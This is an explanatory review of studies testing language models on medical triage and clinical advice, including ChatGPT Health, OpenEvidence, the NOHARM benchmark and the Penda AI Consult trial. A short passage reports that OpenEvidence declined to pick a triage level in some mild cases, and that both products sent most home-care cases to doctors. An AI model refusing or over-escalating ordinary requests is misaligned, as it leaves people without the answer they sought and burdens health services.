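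The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, the model answered correctly at first, then added wrong answers after the participant supplied more details. In two others, it focused on a single term in the participant's message, such as "Saudi Arabia", that was not central to the case. In one conversation, the model recommended calling an incomplete US phone number and Australia's emergency number, although the participants lived in the UK.

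One worrying example, reported in Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*, involved bleeding around the brain, which needs emergency treatment. Two participants told GPT-4o about a headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. The model correctly advised urgent care for the one who wrote that they had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", but told the other, who described the headache a little differently, to lie down in a dark room.

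Thirty conversations are too few to show how common each problem is, but doctors are used to incomplete descriptions and deal with them by asking questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites an old study of 80 new outpatients, in which the diagnosis doctors made after reading the referral letter and interviewing the patient matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases. It argues that most tests of language models begin after someone has questioned the patient and organised their story.

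### Why exam scores and simulated patients didn't predict the results

Bean and colleagues gave the three models the 236 MedQA questions that mentioned conditions relevant to the ten scenarios. The models mostly scored above the 60% pass mark. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions about a topic, but fewer than 20% of the people using it got the matching scenario right. Across the scenarios, exam scores were largely unrelated to participants' results.

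The lack of correlation is weaker evidence than the size of the gap, because some topics had very few questions. There were six on tinnitus and ten on bleeding around the brain, so one lucky answer could raise a score by 10 points or more. The gap exists because participants had to describe symptoms to the model and decide which of its suggestions to believe. They lost most of the correct answers at those two steps, which an exam doesn't include.

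Researchers also test chatbots by having another language model play the patient. Bean and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-4o as the patient, instructing it to act as if it had no medical knowledge, use everyday words and not invent symptoms. They ran ten conversations for each combination of model and scenario, 300 in total. The simulated patients chose the right service 57% of the time and named a relevant condition 61% of the time, well above the results for people.

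The simulated patients' scores were too high, and they mostly did not show which scenarios people find hard. For the choice of service, scenarios with simulated scores 10 points higher had human scores only 2 to 3 points higher on average, with wide margins of error. For naming conditions, the two scores were unrelated. The simulated patients were also too much alike. In 26 of the 30 combinations, either all ten chose the right service or none did, while people given the same scenario varied much more. This is not very surprising, since all ten were the same model with the same instructions and the same complete description of the case.

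Researchers still often use simulated patients because they cost little. *SIM-UT* (October 2026) describes tests of three chatbots with simulated users, including a diabetes and lifestyle coaching service in Kenya that the researchers ran on both ChatGPT and MedGemma. They gave the simulated users different personas, and some of these users mentioned emergency symptoms in the middle of routine questions about diet and exercise. This is a sensible way to find failures before real people run into them, and the personas may make the simulated users less alike. But a pass rate with simulated users can't replace one with real people until someone has compared the two.

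### Newer models and real illness

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the Oxford experiment with models from 2026, but later researchers have reused its conversations. For *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (2026), two raters scored 12 of the conversations on a scale designed to assess doctors' communication skills.

OpenAI says that the experiment used an older version of ChatGPT and that the company has since corrected some of the problems, according to OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026). This may be true, but higher exam scores wouldn't be evidence for it. The models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time on their own, so more medical knowledge could hardly have helped with that task. They had more room to improve in choosing the right service, which they did 56% of the time. Newer models might also ask better questions or make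 their main recommendation clearer, which would address the losses more directly. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on benchmarks, but say it is unclear whether people using them would do better too.

The experiment also differs from real illness in ways that could push the results in either direction. The participants were not ill or frightened, and they earned £2.25, so they may have put in less effort than someone with a sick child would. They had a written list of symptoms, whereas a patient has to notice the symptoms first. But a patient can answer questions that the scenario doesn't cover, such as whether the pain gets worse when lying down. The scenarios were mostly about common conditions, and a chatbot might be more useful for rare ones that are hard to find with a search engine.

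### ChatGPT Health and the 52% figure

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on January 7, 2026. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested it through its website from January 9 to 11. According to their log, it was running on GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model.

They wrote 30 clinical scenarios, each in two versions. One gave only symptoms and medical history, and the other added measurements such as lab results. Three physicians used published guidelines to assign each of the 60 vignettes to a level:

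- A: monitor at home
- B: see a doctor in the next few weeks
- C: see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours
- D: go to the emergency department now

For half of the vignettes, the physicians accepted two neighbouring levels. The team then wrote 16 versions of each vignette, for a total of 960 prompts, by varying the patient's race and gender, whether friends or family had played down the symptoms, and whether the patient had trouble getting care. Each prompt told the chatbot to use only the information in the message, explain its advice in at most 150 words, state its confidence and choose one letter, even if it would normally ask questions.

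The table shows the vignettes with a single correct level.

| Correct level | Scenarios | Answers | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: at home | 4 | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| B: within weeks | 4 | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| C: 24 to 48 hours | 5 | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| D: emergency | 2 | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

The 52% that made headlines is 33 of the 64 answers in the last row, which cover only two scenarios. In the first, a 36-year-old with asthma has been wheezing for 12 hours and has used a rescue inhaler four times with only partial relief. The version with measurements includes low blood oxygen and slightly raised carbon dioxide, which during an asthma attack is a warning of respiratory failure. ChatGPT Health chose C in 28 of the 32 asthma answers, often giving as a reason that the patient could still speak in full sentences. The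 second scenario is diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes in which acids build up in the blood. ChatGPT Health chose C in five of those 32 answers, even though it had identified the condition.

In late January, the team added four textbook emergencies: stroke, a severe allergic reaction, bacterial meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health told the patient to go to the emergency department in all 128 answers. Adding these answers to the original 64 would lower the under-triage rate from 52% to 17%. Both figures depend mostly on which emergencies the researchers chose to include, so neither is an estimate of how often the product misses emergencies among its users. The asthma result is still a serious failure if the physicians' label is right, because the product gave nearly the same answer however the researchers varied the patient.

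The chatbot's stated confidence did not help identify its mistakes. It averaged 79% on correct answers and 76% on wrong ones, and the difference disappeared in comparisons of answers to the same vignette.

The study also found that the chatbot's advice changed more often when friends or family played down the symptoms, but only in the vignettes with two acceptable levels. In those vignettes, the share of answers that differed from the chatbot's baseline answer rose from 3% to 13%. Of all 40 changed answers, 21 moved towards less urgent care. Only three of the 480 answers to these vignettes fell below the lowest acceptable level.

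The results for suicidal patients are more alarming. ChatGPT Health is supposed to show a banner with a crisis hotline when a user may be at risk. The team tested seven scenarios involving suicidal thoughts, each with and without measurements, and the banner appeared for four of the 14 vignettes. In three scenarios, the patient had thought of a method, which is a sign of higher risk, but the banner appeared in 16 of 96 answers. It appeared in 23 of 32 answers to a patient who had no method in mind. For one patient, it appeared every time without lab results and never when the prompt included normal ones. The scenarios were few and the prompts artificial, but it is hard to justify dropping the banner because of normal lab results.

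### Does the one-letter answer cause the failures?

In March 2026, a group at Macquarie University in Sydney argued that the format of the test had produced much of the under-triage. They have since revised their paper substantially. The October version, *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), reports the original experiment and a closer replication.

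In the original experiment, five general models each answered an asthma case 25 times in each of two formats with the same medical content. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 runs when it had to choose a letter, and in all 25 when it could answer in its own words. The count rose from 6 to 25 for Gemini 3 Flash and from 0 to 25 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 recommended emergency care every time in both formats. Answer format also changes exam scores, as the tests without answer options showed, but rarely by this much.

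However, the asthma case was not the one ChatGPT Health had failed. It came from a set of 17 scenarios that language models wrote under a physician's direction. Across the whole set, the gain from patient-style messages and free answers was much smaller, from 63.6% to 70.1%, and the researchers had also changed the system prompt (the standing instructions to the model). They couldn't test ChatGPT Health because it was not available in their region.

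The replication used the 60 original vignettes, in the version with no added race, family or access details. Six general models answered the exact original prompt. They also answered a version rewritten in a patient's style, once in free text and once with a single letter. A physician checked that the rewriting did not change the medical facts. The table shows how many of 12 runs (two per model) recommended the emergency department for each of the four vignettes behind the 52% figure. Two language models judged the free-text answers, and the table gives a range where they disagreed.

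| Vignette | Original prompt, one letter | Patient's wording, free answer | Patient's wording, one letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ketoacidosis, with lab results | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 12 | 3–6 | 12 |
| Asthma, with measurements | 12 | 7–8 | 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Under-triage rate | 17% | 50% | 21% |

This time, the free answers looked worse. Accuracy on all 60 vignettes was also slightly lower with free answers to the patient's wording (78.7%) than with the original prompt (81.8%), but it was 84.4% when the models answered the patient's wording with a letter. Fraile Navarro and colleagues now write that their first claim, that natural conversation improves triage, does not hold in general.

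They blame much of the drop on scoring. Every free-text answer that counted as under-triage had been scored as C, "within 24 to 48 hours". These answers typically advised seeing someone the same day and going to the emergency department if a test result was high or the symptoms returned. The scale has no level between C and "now", so the judges had to round this advice down or up. The experiment can't prove that scoring was the whole problem, because the models wrote a new answer for each format and may have given less urgent advice in free text.

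The asthma label is also open to dispute. The physician who reviewed a sample of answers for Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not agree that the patient had to go to the emergency department immediately. Three physicians and published guidelines supported the original study's classification, so one dissenting opinion doesn't settle the matter, but 28 of the 33 under-triaged answers depend on this label.

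The replication also contains evidence against the idea that the format explains ChatGPT Health's failures. On the asthma vignette that included measurements, the general models recommended the emergency department in all 12 runs with the original prompt. ChatGPT Health chose C with the same prompt, as it did in 13 of the 16 variants of that vignette. Both had to answer with a letter, so that requirement can't explain the difference. Likely explanations are the smaller model or the way OpenAI had set up the product. The general models also differed from one another on the original prompts. Across all 16 variants of the symptom-only asthma vignette, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in every one and Claude Opus 4.6 in seven.

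None of these tests let the model have a conversation. About 60% of the free answers gave advice that depended on something the model didn't know, such as a blood sugar reading, and 37% included a direct question to the patient. In real use, the patient could reply and the model could change its advice. Fraile Navarro and colleagues think the most important missing experiment is a test with several turns, in which the patient's replies are written in advance. Such a test would show whether models ask for the right facts, but not whether worried people answer clearly or follow the advice, which is where many of the Oxford participants went wrong.

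### How the researchers and OpenAI responded

The journal's reviewers had raised many of the same objections before publication, including the forced letter answers, the unrealistic prompts and the small number of emergencies. In their published reply, Ramaswamy and colleagues said they had chosen the fixed format so that answers would fit the four levels without later interpretation, and that they had not tried any other prompt. They listed the format as a limitation. They also argued that 52% was probably a lower bound for real use, because real patients give messier information than the vignettes did.

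That argument is weaker than it seems because patients can answer follow-up questions, which the prompt ruled out, even though they may also leave out a key symptom, as many did in the Oxford study. In the replication, the patient's wording made little difference on the four emergency vignettes when the models answered with a letter. But the rewritten messages still contained every fact, so they don't show what happens when a patient forgets one. Ramaswamy and colleagues do not appear to have published a separate answer to the Macquarie critique. They plan to test updated versions of ChatGPT Health, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026).

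OpenAI said it welcomed the research but that the study did not reflect how people use ChatGPT Health. A spokesperson told Medical Economics that the product is built for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, rather than for a single recommendation from a single prompt. The company also said it continuously updates the model, according to Pulse, a magazine for British doctors. Healthcare Brew (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying the product "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment".

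The objection about conversations is reasonable, and the Macquarie results partly support it. The disclaimer is less convincing, because OpenAI also promotes the product as a way to find out how urgently to see a doctor, and people who ask that question will probably act on the answer. The journal's editors asked for data on actual use, but Ramaswamy and colleagues had none. OpenAI is in a much better position to supply it.

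### The same test on OpenEvidence

In *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026) gave the same 960 prompts to OpenEvidence, a tool for physicians that looks up medical literature before it answers. Mahmud Omar and Eyal Klang worked on both this study and the earlier ChatGPT Health study.

| | ChatGPT Health | OpenEvidence |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies under-triaged | 51.6% | 12.5% |
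| Home-care cases sent to a doctor or hospital | 64.8% | 68.0% |
| Effect when family or friends played down symptoms | Yes, in borderline cases | None detected |

OpenEvidence's 12.5% is eight of 64 answers, all to vignettes without measurements. It declined to choose a level in 65 of the 960 answers (6.8%), always for a patient with only symptoms and a mild problem. Jia and colleagues excluded these refusals when they calculated its accuracy, which was 71.3% for vignettes with a single correct level. They recommend counting refusals as a separate result, since a refusal could be either sensible caution or an unanswered question.

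These results also suggest that the format only partly explains the 52%, because a different product did much better on the same benchmark. They are less useful for comparing the products' safety in general, because the emergencies cover the same two conditions and the researchers compared OpenEvidence with ChatGPT Health's earlier results rather than testing both at the same time.

The safer record with emergencies came with many false alarms. Both products sent about two-thirds of the home-care cases to a doctor or hospital. That advice would noticeably increase demand on a health system if millions of people followed it. In the Oxford experiment, people who used a chatbot did not choose significantly more urgent care than the control group, so a cautious chatbot doesn't necessarily make its users cautious. OpenEvidence is also a tool for physicians, who can overrule its advice or examine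 the patient, but the test included no physicians.

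## What happens when the models are tested on clinicians' work?

Language models might be safer when clinicians use them, because clinicians can describe a case in medical terms and are better able than most patients to reject bad advice. But a hospital choosing a model often has little evidence except exam scores, which predict performance on clinical tasks only moderately well.

### How far exam scores predict clinical performance

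Kim and Yoon (2025), in *Questioning Our Questions*, gathered 702 results for 85 models from 168 studies published between January 2023 and January 2025. Each study tested at least three models on a clinical task, such as making a diagnosis or answering patients' questions. They compared the models' rankings on each task with their rankings on various benchmarks. MedQA predicted the clinical rankings best, with a rank correlation of 0.59.

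They also calculated Kendall's tau, which is easier to interpret. It is the share of model pairs that come in the same order on both tests, minus the share that come in the opposite order. For MedQA it was 0.52. Leaving ties aside,

share of pairs in the same order = (1 + 0.52) / 2 = 76%.

If two models differ on MedQA, the one with the higher score should also do better on the clinical task about three times in four, which is good enough to rule out weak models. Part of this link exists because some models are better in general. GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, predicted the clinical results as well as MedMCQA did (both about 0.54), and HumanEval, a test of writing computer code, came close (0.52).

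The correlation measures only whether the models rank in the same order on the exam and with patients, so it could be perfect even if every model gave dangerous advice.

Many of the "clinical" results also came from tests that resembled exams. Two-thirds were scores on multiple-choice questions, and 16% used questions from medical board exams. MedQA scores predicted results on board exam questions well, but they predicted results on vignettes and patients' common questions much less well. They were also poor predictors of how well models communicate with patients, manage a whole case or extract information from records. The overall figure of 0.59 therefore probably overstates how well exam scores predict performance in everyday clinical work.

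Each task had only 3.6 models on average, and with three models a rank correlation can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1. About 42% of the medical benchmark scores were missing, so Kim and Yoon estimated them from each model's other scores. When they hid some known scores to check the method, the estimates were off by two points on average. That error hardly matters when comparing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4, but it is larger than many of the gaps between today's leading models.

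### Getting a whole case right

Exam scores count each question separately, whereas a doctor has to make a series of good decisions for the same patient. Suppose a case takes five steps, from choosing the first test to planning the follow-up, and a model gets each step right 90% of the time. If its mistakes are independent of one another, it gets the whole case right

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.59, or 59% of the time.

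The estimated share of cases the model gets entirely right depends heavily on the assumption that its mistakes are independent. That share would be 90% if all the mistakes fell on the same patients, but only 50% if no patient had more than one.

In September 2025, Cha, Zhao and Zong tested general models on 189 cases from the Chinese medical licensing exam, each with two to four questions (*Large Language Model Performance on Multistep Clinical Cases*, 2026). A model passed a case only if it answered every question correctly. The last column shows the pass rate expected if mistakes were independent.

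| Model | Questions right | Whole cases right | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.9% | 79.9% | 76.6% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 89.6% | 76.2% | 76.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.8% | 71.4% | 68.6% |
| GPT-4o | 83.5% | 65.6% | 64.4% |

The models' case scores are close to what multiplying their accuracies on the individual questions would predict, partly because the researchers asked each question in a new conversation. A wrong diagnosis in the first question therefore could not lead the model to the wrong treatment in the second. A physician judged that later questions depended on earlier ones in 156 of the 189 cases, so running each case as one conversation would be a more realistic test.

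Cha and colleagues also found that the gap between the two scores halved as the model grew, from 26 points for the smallest version of Qwen2.5 to 13.5 points for the largest. Larger models don't necessarily handle cases more coherently, because independent mistakes could explain the smallest version's gap. It got 74.4% of the questions right, and the cases averaged 2.5 questions, so with independent mistakes it would get all the questions right in about 0.744^2.5, or 48%, of the cases, which is close to its actual score of 48.1%.

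Whole-case scoring is stricter than question scoring, but it still gives every mistake the same weight. A model that doesn't book a routine check-up fails the case, as does one that misses a heart attack.

### How often could the advice cause severe harm?

*First, do NOHARM* (2025) describes a benchmark that weighs mistakes by the harm they could do. The researchers, from Stanford, Harvard's hospitals and the University of California, San Francisco, published a full revision in July 2026 that covers 20 language models and four clinical products.

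The cases come from real consultations at Stanford, where a primary care doctor can send a specialist a written question about a patient and receive written advice. The researchers drew 100 cases, ten in each of ten specialties, from 4,356 of these exchanges from 2023 and 2024. Physicians changed details such as exact ages and lab values so that nobody could identify the patients. Specialists then checked the cases and, in 61%, made small changes to the advice or filled in missing information. The researchers also wrote ten variants of each case, with details that should not affect the advice.

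Eight models proposed both good and bad actions for every case, to cover what a model might recommend. Merging duplicates left 4,249 options, about 42 per case. Three board-certified physicians, at least two of them specialists, rated each option from 1 to 9 without seeing one another's ratings. A 9 means that the doctor should take the action and that omitting it could cause severe harm, while a 1 means that taking it could cause severe harm. An error counted as severe only if all three physicians rated it that way. Their ratings were within one point of one another on 84% of the clearly appropriate or inappropriate options.

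One case involves a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma who had a severe reaction to an infusion of nivolumab, a cancer drug. She wants to continue, and her next dose is due in two weeks. GPT-5.5 advised holding the dose, talking to her oncologist and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested going ahead with a slower infusion and drugs to dampen the reaction. The researchers present this as the weaker answer.

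Depending on the system, between 2.9% and 24.6% of answers had the potential for severe harm. AMBOSS reports in *Independent benchmark* (2026) that its own product, LiSA, had the lowest rate. Among the general models, rates ranged from 8.9% for GPT-5.5 to about 24.5% for Llama 4 Maverick, according to Klaus and MacCarthy's *Millions Ask Chatbots About Their Health. Too Many Answers Could Hurt Them* (2026).

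More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, in which the model left out something the patient needed. A hypothetical doctor who did nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of the cases. Doing nothing can only cause errors of omission, so about 37 of the 100 cases must have had at least one essential action. If between 80% and 100% of GPT-5.5's severe errors were omissions, it missed an essential action in roughly a fifth to a quarter of those cases.

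Klaus and MacCarthy overstate the evidence when they conclude that GPT-5.5 gives potentially harmful answers to almost one in ten health questions. Primary care doctors had found the test cases hard enough to send to a specialist, and the researchers describe their rates as indicators for this set of cases, not as rates of harm in practice. Language models from Google graded the answers. They agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another, but they often counted an action as missing when an answer implied it without stating it. Many of the omissions were advice to the patient or plans for follow-up, which a doctor might add without being told.

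Other features of the design make the rates too low. An omission that two of the three physicians considered severe counts only as moderate. The specialists also filled gaps in the cases that a doctor typing a question between appointments may leave open.

Having a second model check the first one's answer helped in some set-ups, mainly when the final reviewer was strong. Reviews by a model from a different company scored 2.6 points higher than a model's reviews of its own work, probably because models from different companies make different mistakes.

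The researchers also checked whether developers could cheat by training on the 30% of cases they had released publicly. They fine-tuned a small medical model, MedGemma 4B, on those cases, and it did almost perfectly on them but much worse on the private ones. None of the 24 systems in the main comparison showed this pattern.

### General models against clinical products

The four clinical products in *First, do NOHARM* (LiSA, OpenEvidence, Doximity Ask and Glass Health) search medical articles or guidelines before they answer, and they did better than the general models. Mullie (2026) stresses in the blog post *Doximity Outranks OpenEvidence, Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study* that Doximity's product beat GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, both released in 2026.

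In June 2026, Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone, a hospital system in New York, reported the opposite in *Nature Medicine*. They compared three general models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, with OpenEvidence and with UpToDate Expert AI, which is built on a reference work that many doctors use. The benchmark questions came from MedQA and from HealthBench, OpenAI's set of realistic medical conversations, and three language models graded the answers (Spichak, *Generalist Versus Specialist*, 2026).

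EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports that Gemini scored highest on MedQA, at 97.4%, and that GPT and Claude also beat the medical AI tools OpenEvidence (89.6%) and UpToDate (88.4%). The gap was wider on HealthBench, where GPT scored 88.0%, Gemini 79.3%, Claude 77.0%, OpenEvidence 62.6% and UpToDate 61.3%.

Peer reviewers objected that the general models had probably been trained on the benchmark questions and their answers. The NYU team therefore added 100 questions based on real queries from physicians. Three physicians, chosen at random from a group of twelve, rated each answer for correctness, completeness, clarity and safety without knowing which system wrote it. The general models again scored higher.

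Adam Rodman and Marzyeh Ghassemi, researchers who were not involved in the study, told Spichak that this was its most convincing part. Ghassemi also thought it would favour the general models because they write more fluently. UpToDate complained that nobody could reproduce the sample, since the NYU team had published only its scoring guide and some example questions. However, keeping the full set private stops developers from training on it.

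OpenEvidence called for a retraction. It said that the researchers had asked for access to its software to build a competing product, and that the paper appeared after the company refused. Oermann stands by the results and says the team disclosed its interests as the journal requires. In a later preprint, OpenEvidence did better than the general models, but the company helped develop and carry out the data collection and paid the physicians who rated the answers.

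Several things could explain why *First, do NOHARM* and the NYU study disagree. The NOHARM score rewards complete advice. The clinical products had built-in instructions to give it, but the general models gave their most complete advice only when prompted to do so. The studies also tested different products. The NYU study did not include LiSA, which came first in NOHARM, and the four products in NOHARM did not include UpToDate.

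The systems also change quickly. By September 2026, OpenEvidence had a new model, Darwin, that scored 100% on MedQA, according to *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* (Bruce, 2026). A perfect score is a little suspicious because physicians in Google's Med-Gemini study rejected some of the benchmark's recorded answers. Darwin must have given the same wrong answers unless OpenEvidence corrected the answer key or the physicians were mistaken.

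### Physicians with and without a model

In April 2026, the NOHARM researchers ran a randomised study of what happens when doctors use the models' advice, which none of these comparisons tested. They recruited 101 generalist physicians in the US, who each wrote plans for six of the cases. The physicians could use web searches and reference works but no AI for two cases, chat with GPT-5.4 for two, and use anything they liked for two. The researchers varied the order and scored the 606 plans in the same way as the models' answers.

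The physicians wrote modestly better plans with GPT-5.4 than without AI, but they still scored below the leading models working alone. GPT-5.4 often suggested appropriate actions that the physicians left out of their plans. The same problem appeared in the Oxford experiment, where members of the public left out most of the models' correct suggestions.

Only 72 of the 101 physicians appear to have sent the assistant a message, and those who did averaged only 1.8 messages per case. Sending more messages was not associated with better plans.

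If physicians had added everything GPT-5.4 suggested to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the physicians' plans or GPT-5.4's advice alone, because each included things the other missed. This calculation assumes that physicians accept every suggestion, including the bad ones, and the score rewards completeness. Doctors writing a plan for a study may leave out routine advice that they would give a patient in person. In an earlier trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues, physicians using a language model did significantly worse than the model alone.

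### When the advice is wrong

Doctors can ignore good advice, but they can also follow bad advice and harm patients. The best-known evidence that they follow bad advice comes from mammography and predates doctors' wide use of language models. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) showed radiologists breast X-rays together with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggested rating was wrong, radiologists, including very experienced ones, were much more likely to get it wrong themselves. Psychologists call this tendency automation bias.

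Unlike a numerical rating, a language model's answer can include a fluent argument for a mistake, and it may give no sign of doubt. In the radiology study of overconfidence, the models were usually confident in their most dangerous errors.

Physicians' satisfaction with an answer also seems to be a poor measure of its quality. In *Real World Human-LLM Interactions* (Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues, 2026), five physicians at an Israeli hospital asked GPT-4o, o1 and OpenEvidence about their own difficult cases. They gave the answers a median rating of 4 out of 5, but their ratings were unrelated to whether the answers cited accurate and relevant papers.

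Later, the same physicians received four answers to each of 25 new questions, three from the models and one from a human researcher, without knowing which was which. They gave the model and human answers similar overall ratings but found the human answers more reliable and clearer. The study was small, with only five physicians, and used older models, and a wrong citation doesn't always mean wrong advice. Still, it is a reason to be cautious about comparisons that depend on physicians' ratings, including the one on the 100 queries at NYU, although the NYU physicians had a scoring guide.

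Most of the severe errors in *First, do NOHARM* were omissions. A doctor who reads a model's plan carefully can spot a dangerous drug dose, but a missing test is much harder to notice because the plan can look complete without it. Review by a doctor is therefore a weaker safeguard than it sounds, unless the doctor works out a plan before reading the model's.

### AI Consult in Kenya

The largest tests with real patients took place at Penda Health, a private chain of clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma rather than a medical degree, see most of the patients. Penda built a tool called AI Consult into its electronic records, using a general model from OpenAI, which was a partner in the first study. The model automatically reads the notes during the visit and comments on them. It shows a red alert if it classifies anything in them as wrong or harmful,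 but the clinical officer decides what to do.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), a study by Penda and OpenAI, covered about 40,000 visits. Clinicians with the AI tool made fewer errors in diagnosis and treatment. The researchers estimated that introducing it throughout Penda would prevent diagnostic errors in 22,000 visits a year and treatment errors in 29,000. All the clinicians who answered a survey said it improved their care, and 75% called the improvement substantial. The researchers add that these gains required an active effort to get clinicians to use the tool.

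In a later randomised trial, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*) assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult, which ran on GPT-4o. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 and contacted them afterwards. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts.

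| | With AI Consult | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Deaths or hospital admissions | 14 | 17 |

The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, but the adjusted odds of failure were 23% lower (odds ratio 0.77). The two patient groups were spread unevenly across the clinics, which can produce this kind of reversal. At one clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinical officer with the tool and 401 saw one without it, while at another the numbers were 90 and 585. If some clinics have sicker patients, a raw comparison mixes the effect of the tool with differences between clinics. The adjustment accounts for differences between clinics and between clinical officers.

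Even after adjustment, the difference could easily be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.55 to 1.08. The researchers' best estimate is five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more, so a large benefit is unlikely but a small one is possible. Large improvements were hard to achieve because about 98% of patients did not have a treatment failure even without the tool, and Penda already audits its clinicians' work.

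The records clearly improved. Experts reviewed 2,000 visits and were more likely to approve of the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes when the clinical officer had the tool (odds ratios of about 1.7 for each). This agrees with the 2025 study. Some of the improvement may come from fuller writing rather than better care, since clinicians knew that a model was reading their notes.

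Most other measures hardly changed. Clinical officers with the tool were no better at prescribing malaria drugs, prescribing antibiotics to feverish patients, or diagnosing high blood pressure and malnutrition. Patients were equally satisfied. Spending on antibiotics fell by about $0.15 per patient, more than the $0.04 per patient it cost to run the model, though such a system has other costs too.

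The experts also reviewed 1,000 cases in which the model had raised a red alert. They considered its advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 91.8% of them, and at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 4.2%. Clinical officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts thought that the clinical officer's choice was unjustified in 71.6% of cases. Because most of the advice was sound, the larger problem was probably that clinicians followed it too little, as with the US physicians. But the sample includes only cases with an alert, so it can't show how often the model failed to raise one when something was wrong.

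An average over 14 days can also miss rare benefits. Njeri, a clinical officer, heard a whooshing sound in a baby's chest that turned out to be a heart defect, and credited AI Consult, according to Michigan Public (2026). "That's something I would have missed on any other day," she said. One story can't show whether she would have missed it, and a trial would need a great many patients to measure such cases. Simulations suggested that detecting a modest difference in deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients, and Agweyu and colleagues decided not to extend the trial.

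## What testing is proposed before a system is used near patients?

Few health systems can run a trial as large as Agweyu and colleagues would have needed to study deaths and hospital admissions, so most evidence about rare, serious mistakes has to come from smaller, earlier checks. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, a 2026 proposal, distinguishes two kinds of check. Tests on a fixed set of cases can establish that a model's output is plausible. Finding out whether the model helps or harms patients requires comparing results when clinicians use it in their normal work with results under usual care.

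The sequence below combines proposals from several groups and applies them to an imaginary system. A group of clinics has fine-tuned a classifier on a few hundred of its own patient messages, much as Shifa and colleagues did, to flag urgent ones. The clinics receive 10,000 messages a month, about 100 of which (1%) describe an emergency.

### Writing down the purpose and the worst errors

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, propose MedCheck, a list of 46 criteria for medical benchmarks. Under the first group, developers should define which abilities they are testing, for which clinical use and in which specialties, and consider the risks in the model's output. The same advice applies to a product, because without a written purpose, a tool tested for sorting messages can end up being used to answer them.

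For the classifier, the statement might be that it screens new messages from adults and moves the ones it flags to the top of a nurse's queue. It doesn't reply to patients or close messages, and a nurse still reads every message by the end of the day. If the classifier missed an emergency, the message would then wait hours rather than days, which is bad but much better than never being read.

The clinics also have to decide how many errors they can accept. For triage without a physician, Basu and colleagues required sensitivity and specificity of at least 80%. In these clinics, a classifier that just met that standard would miss 20 emergencies and raise 1,980 false alarms a month. Suppose the clinics instead allow it to miss at most 1% of emergencies and to flag at most 1,000 messages a month. If the doctors and nurses can't agree on such limits, the project should stop, because without them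 no later result could count as a failure.

### Checking the labels

Chen and colleagues' criteria also call for experts to review the data and for someone to validate the recorded answers. This check would catch a classifier that has learned one doctor's habits or mistakes. Three clinicians could label the messages without seeing one another's labels or the model's output, as Basu's physicians did.

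Testing whether a classifier misses no more than 1% of emergencies requires very accurate labels. If the test contains 300 messages labeled as emergencies, the classifier may miss three. But if 3% of those labels are wrong, about the rate that physicians estimated for MedQA's answer key, nine of the messages aren't emergencies, and a perfect classifier would appear to have missed nine. The clinicians should therefore reread every apparent miss before counting it.

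They should also reread messages labelled routine, because an emergency mislabelled as routine does more damage. The classifier learns to treat similar messages as routine, and the test then counts that as correct.

The clinics should stop and rewrite their categories if the clinicians often disagree about what counts as an emergency. In the epilepsy study described earlier, all five specialists agreed on only 13 of the 60 messages that most of them called urgent. With that much disagreement, a limit of "at most 1% missed" would have no clear meaning.

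### How many emergencies are enough?

The model is next tested on local messages it has never seen. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in context*, identify the lack of local evidence on performance, equity and safety as a major gap. A local test can reveal that a model has learned another hospital's practices, or that it works badly for some of the clinic's own patients.

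The test messages should be newer than the training messages and come from different patients. Basu and colleagues split almost three years of messages at random between training and testing, and acknowledge that this could hide changes over time. They also found that 41 of their 1,679 test patients had other messages in the training set, though they reported a separate analysis without those patients.

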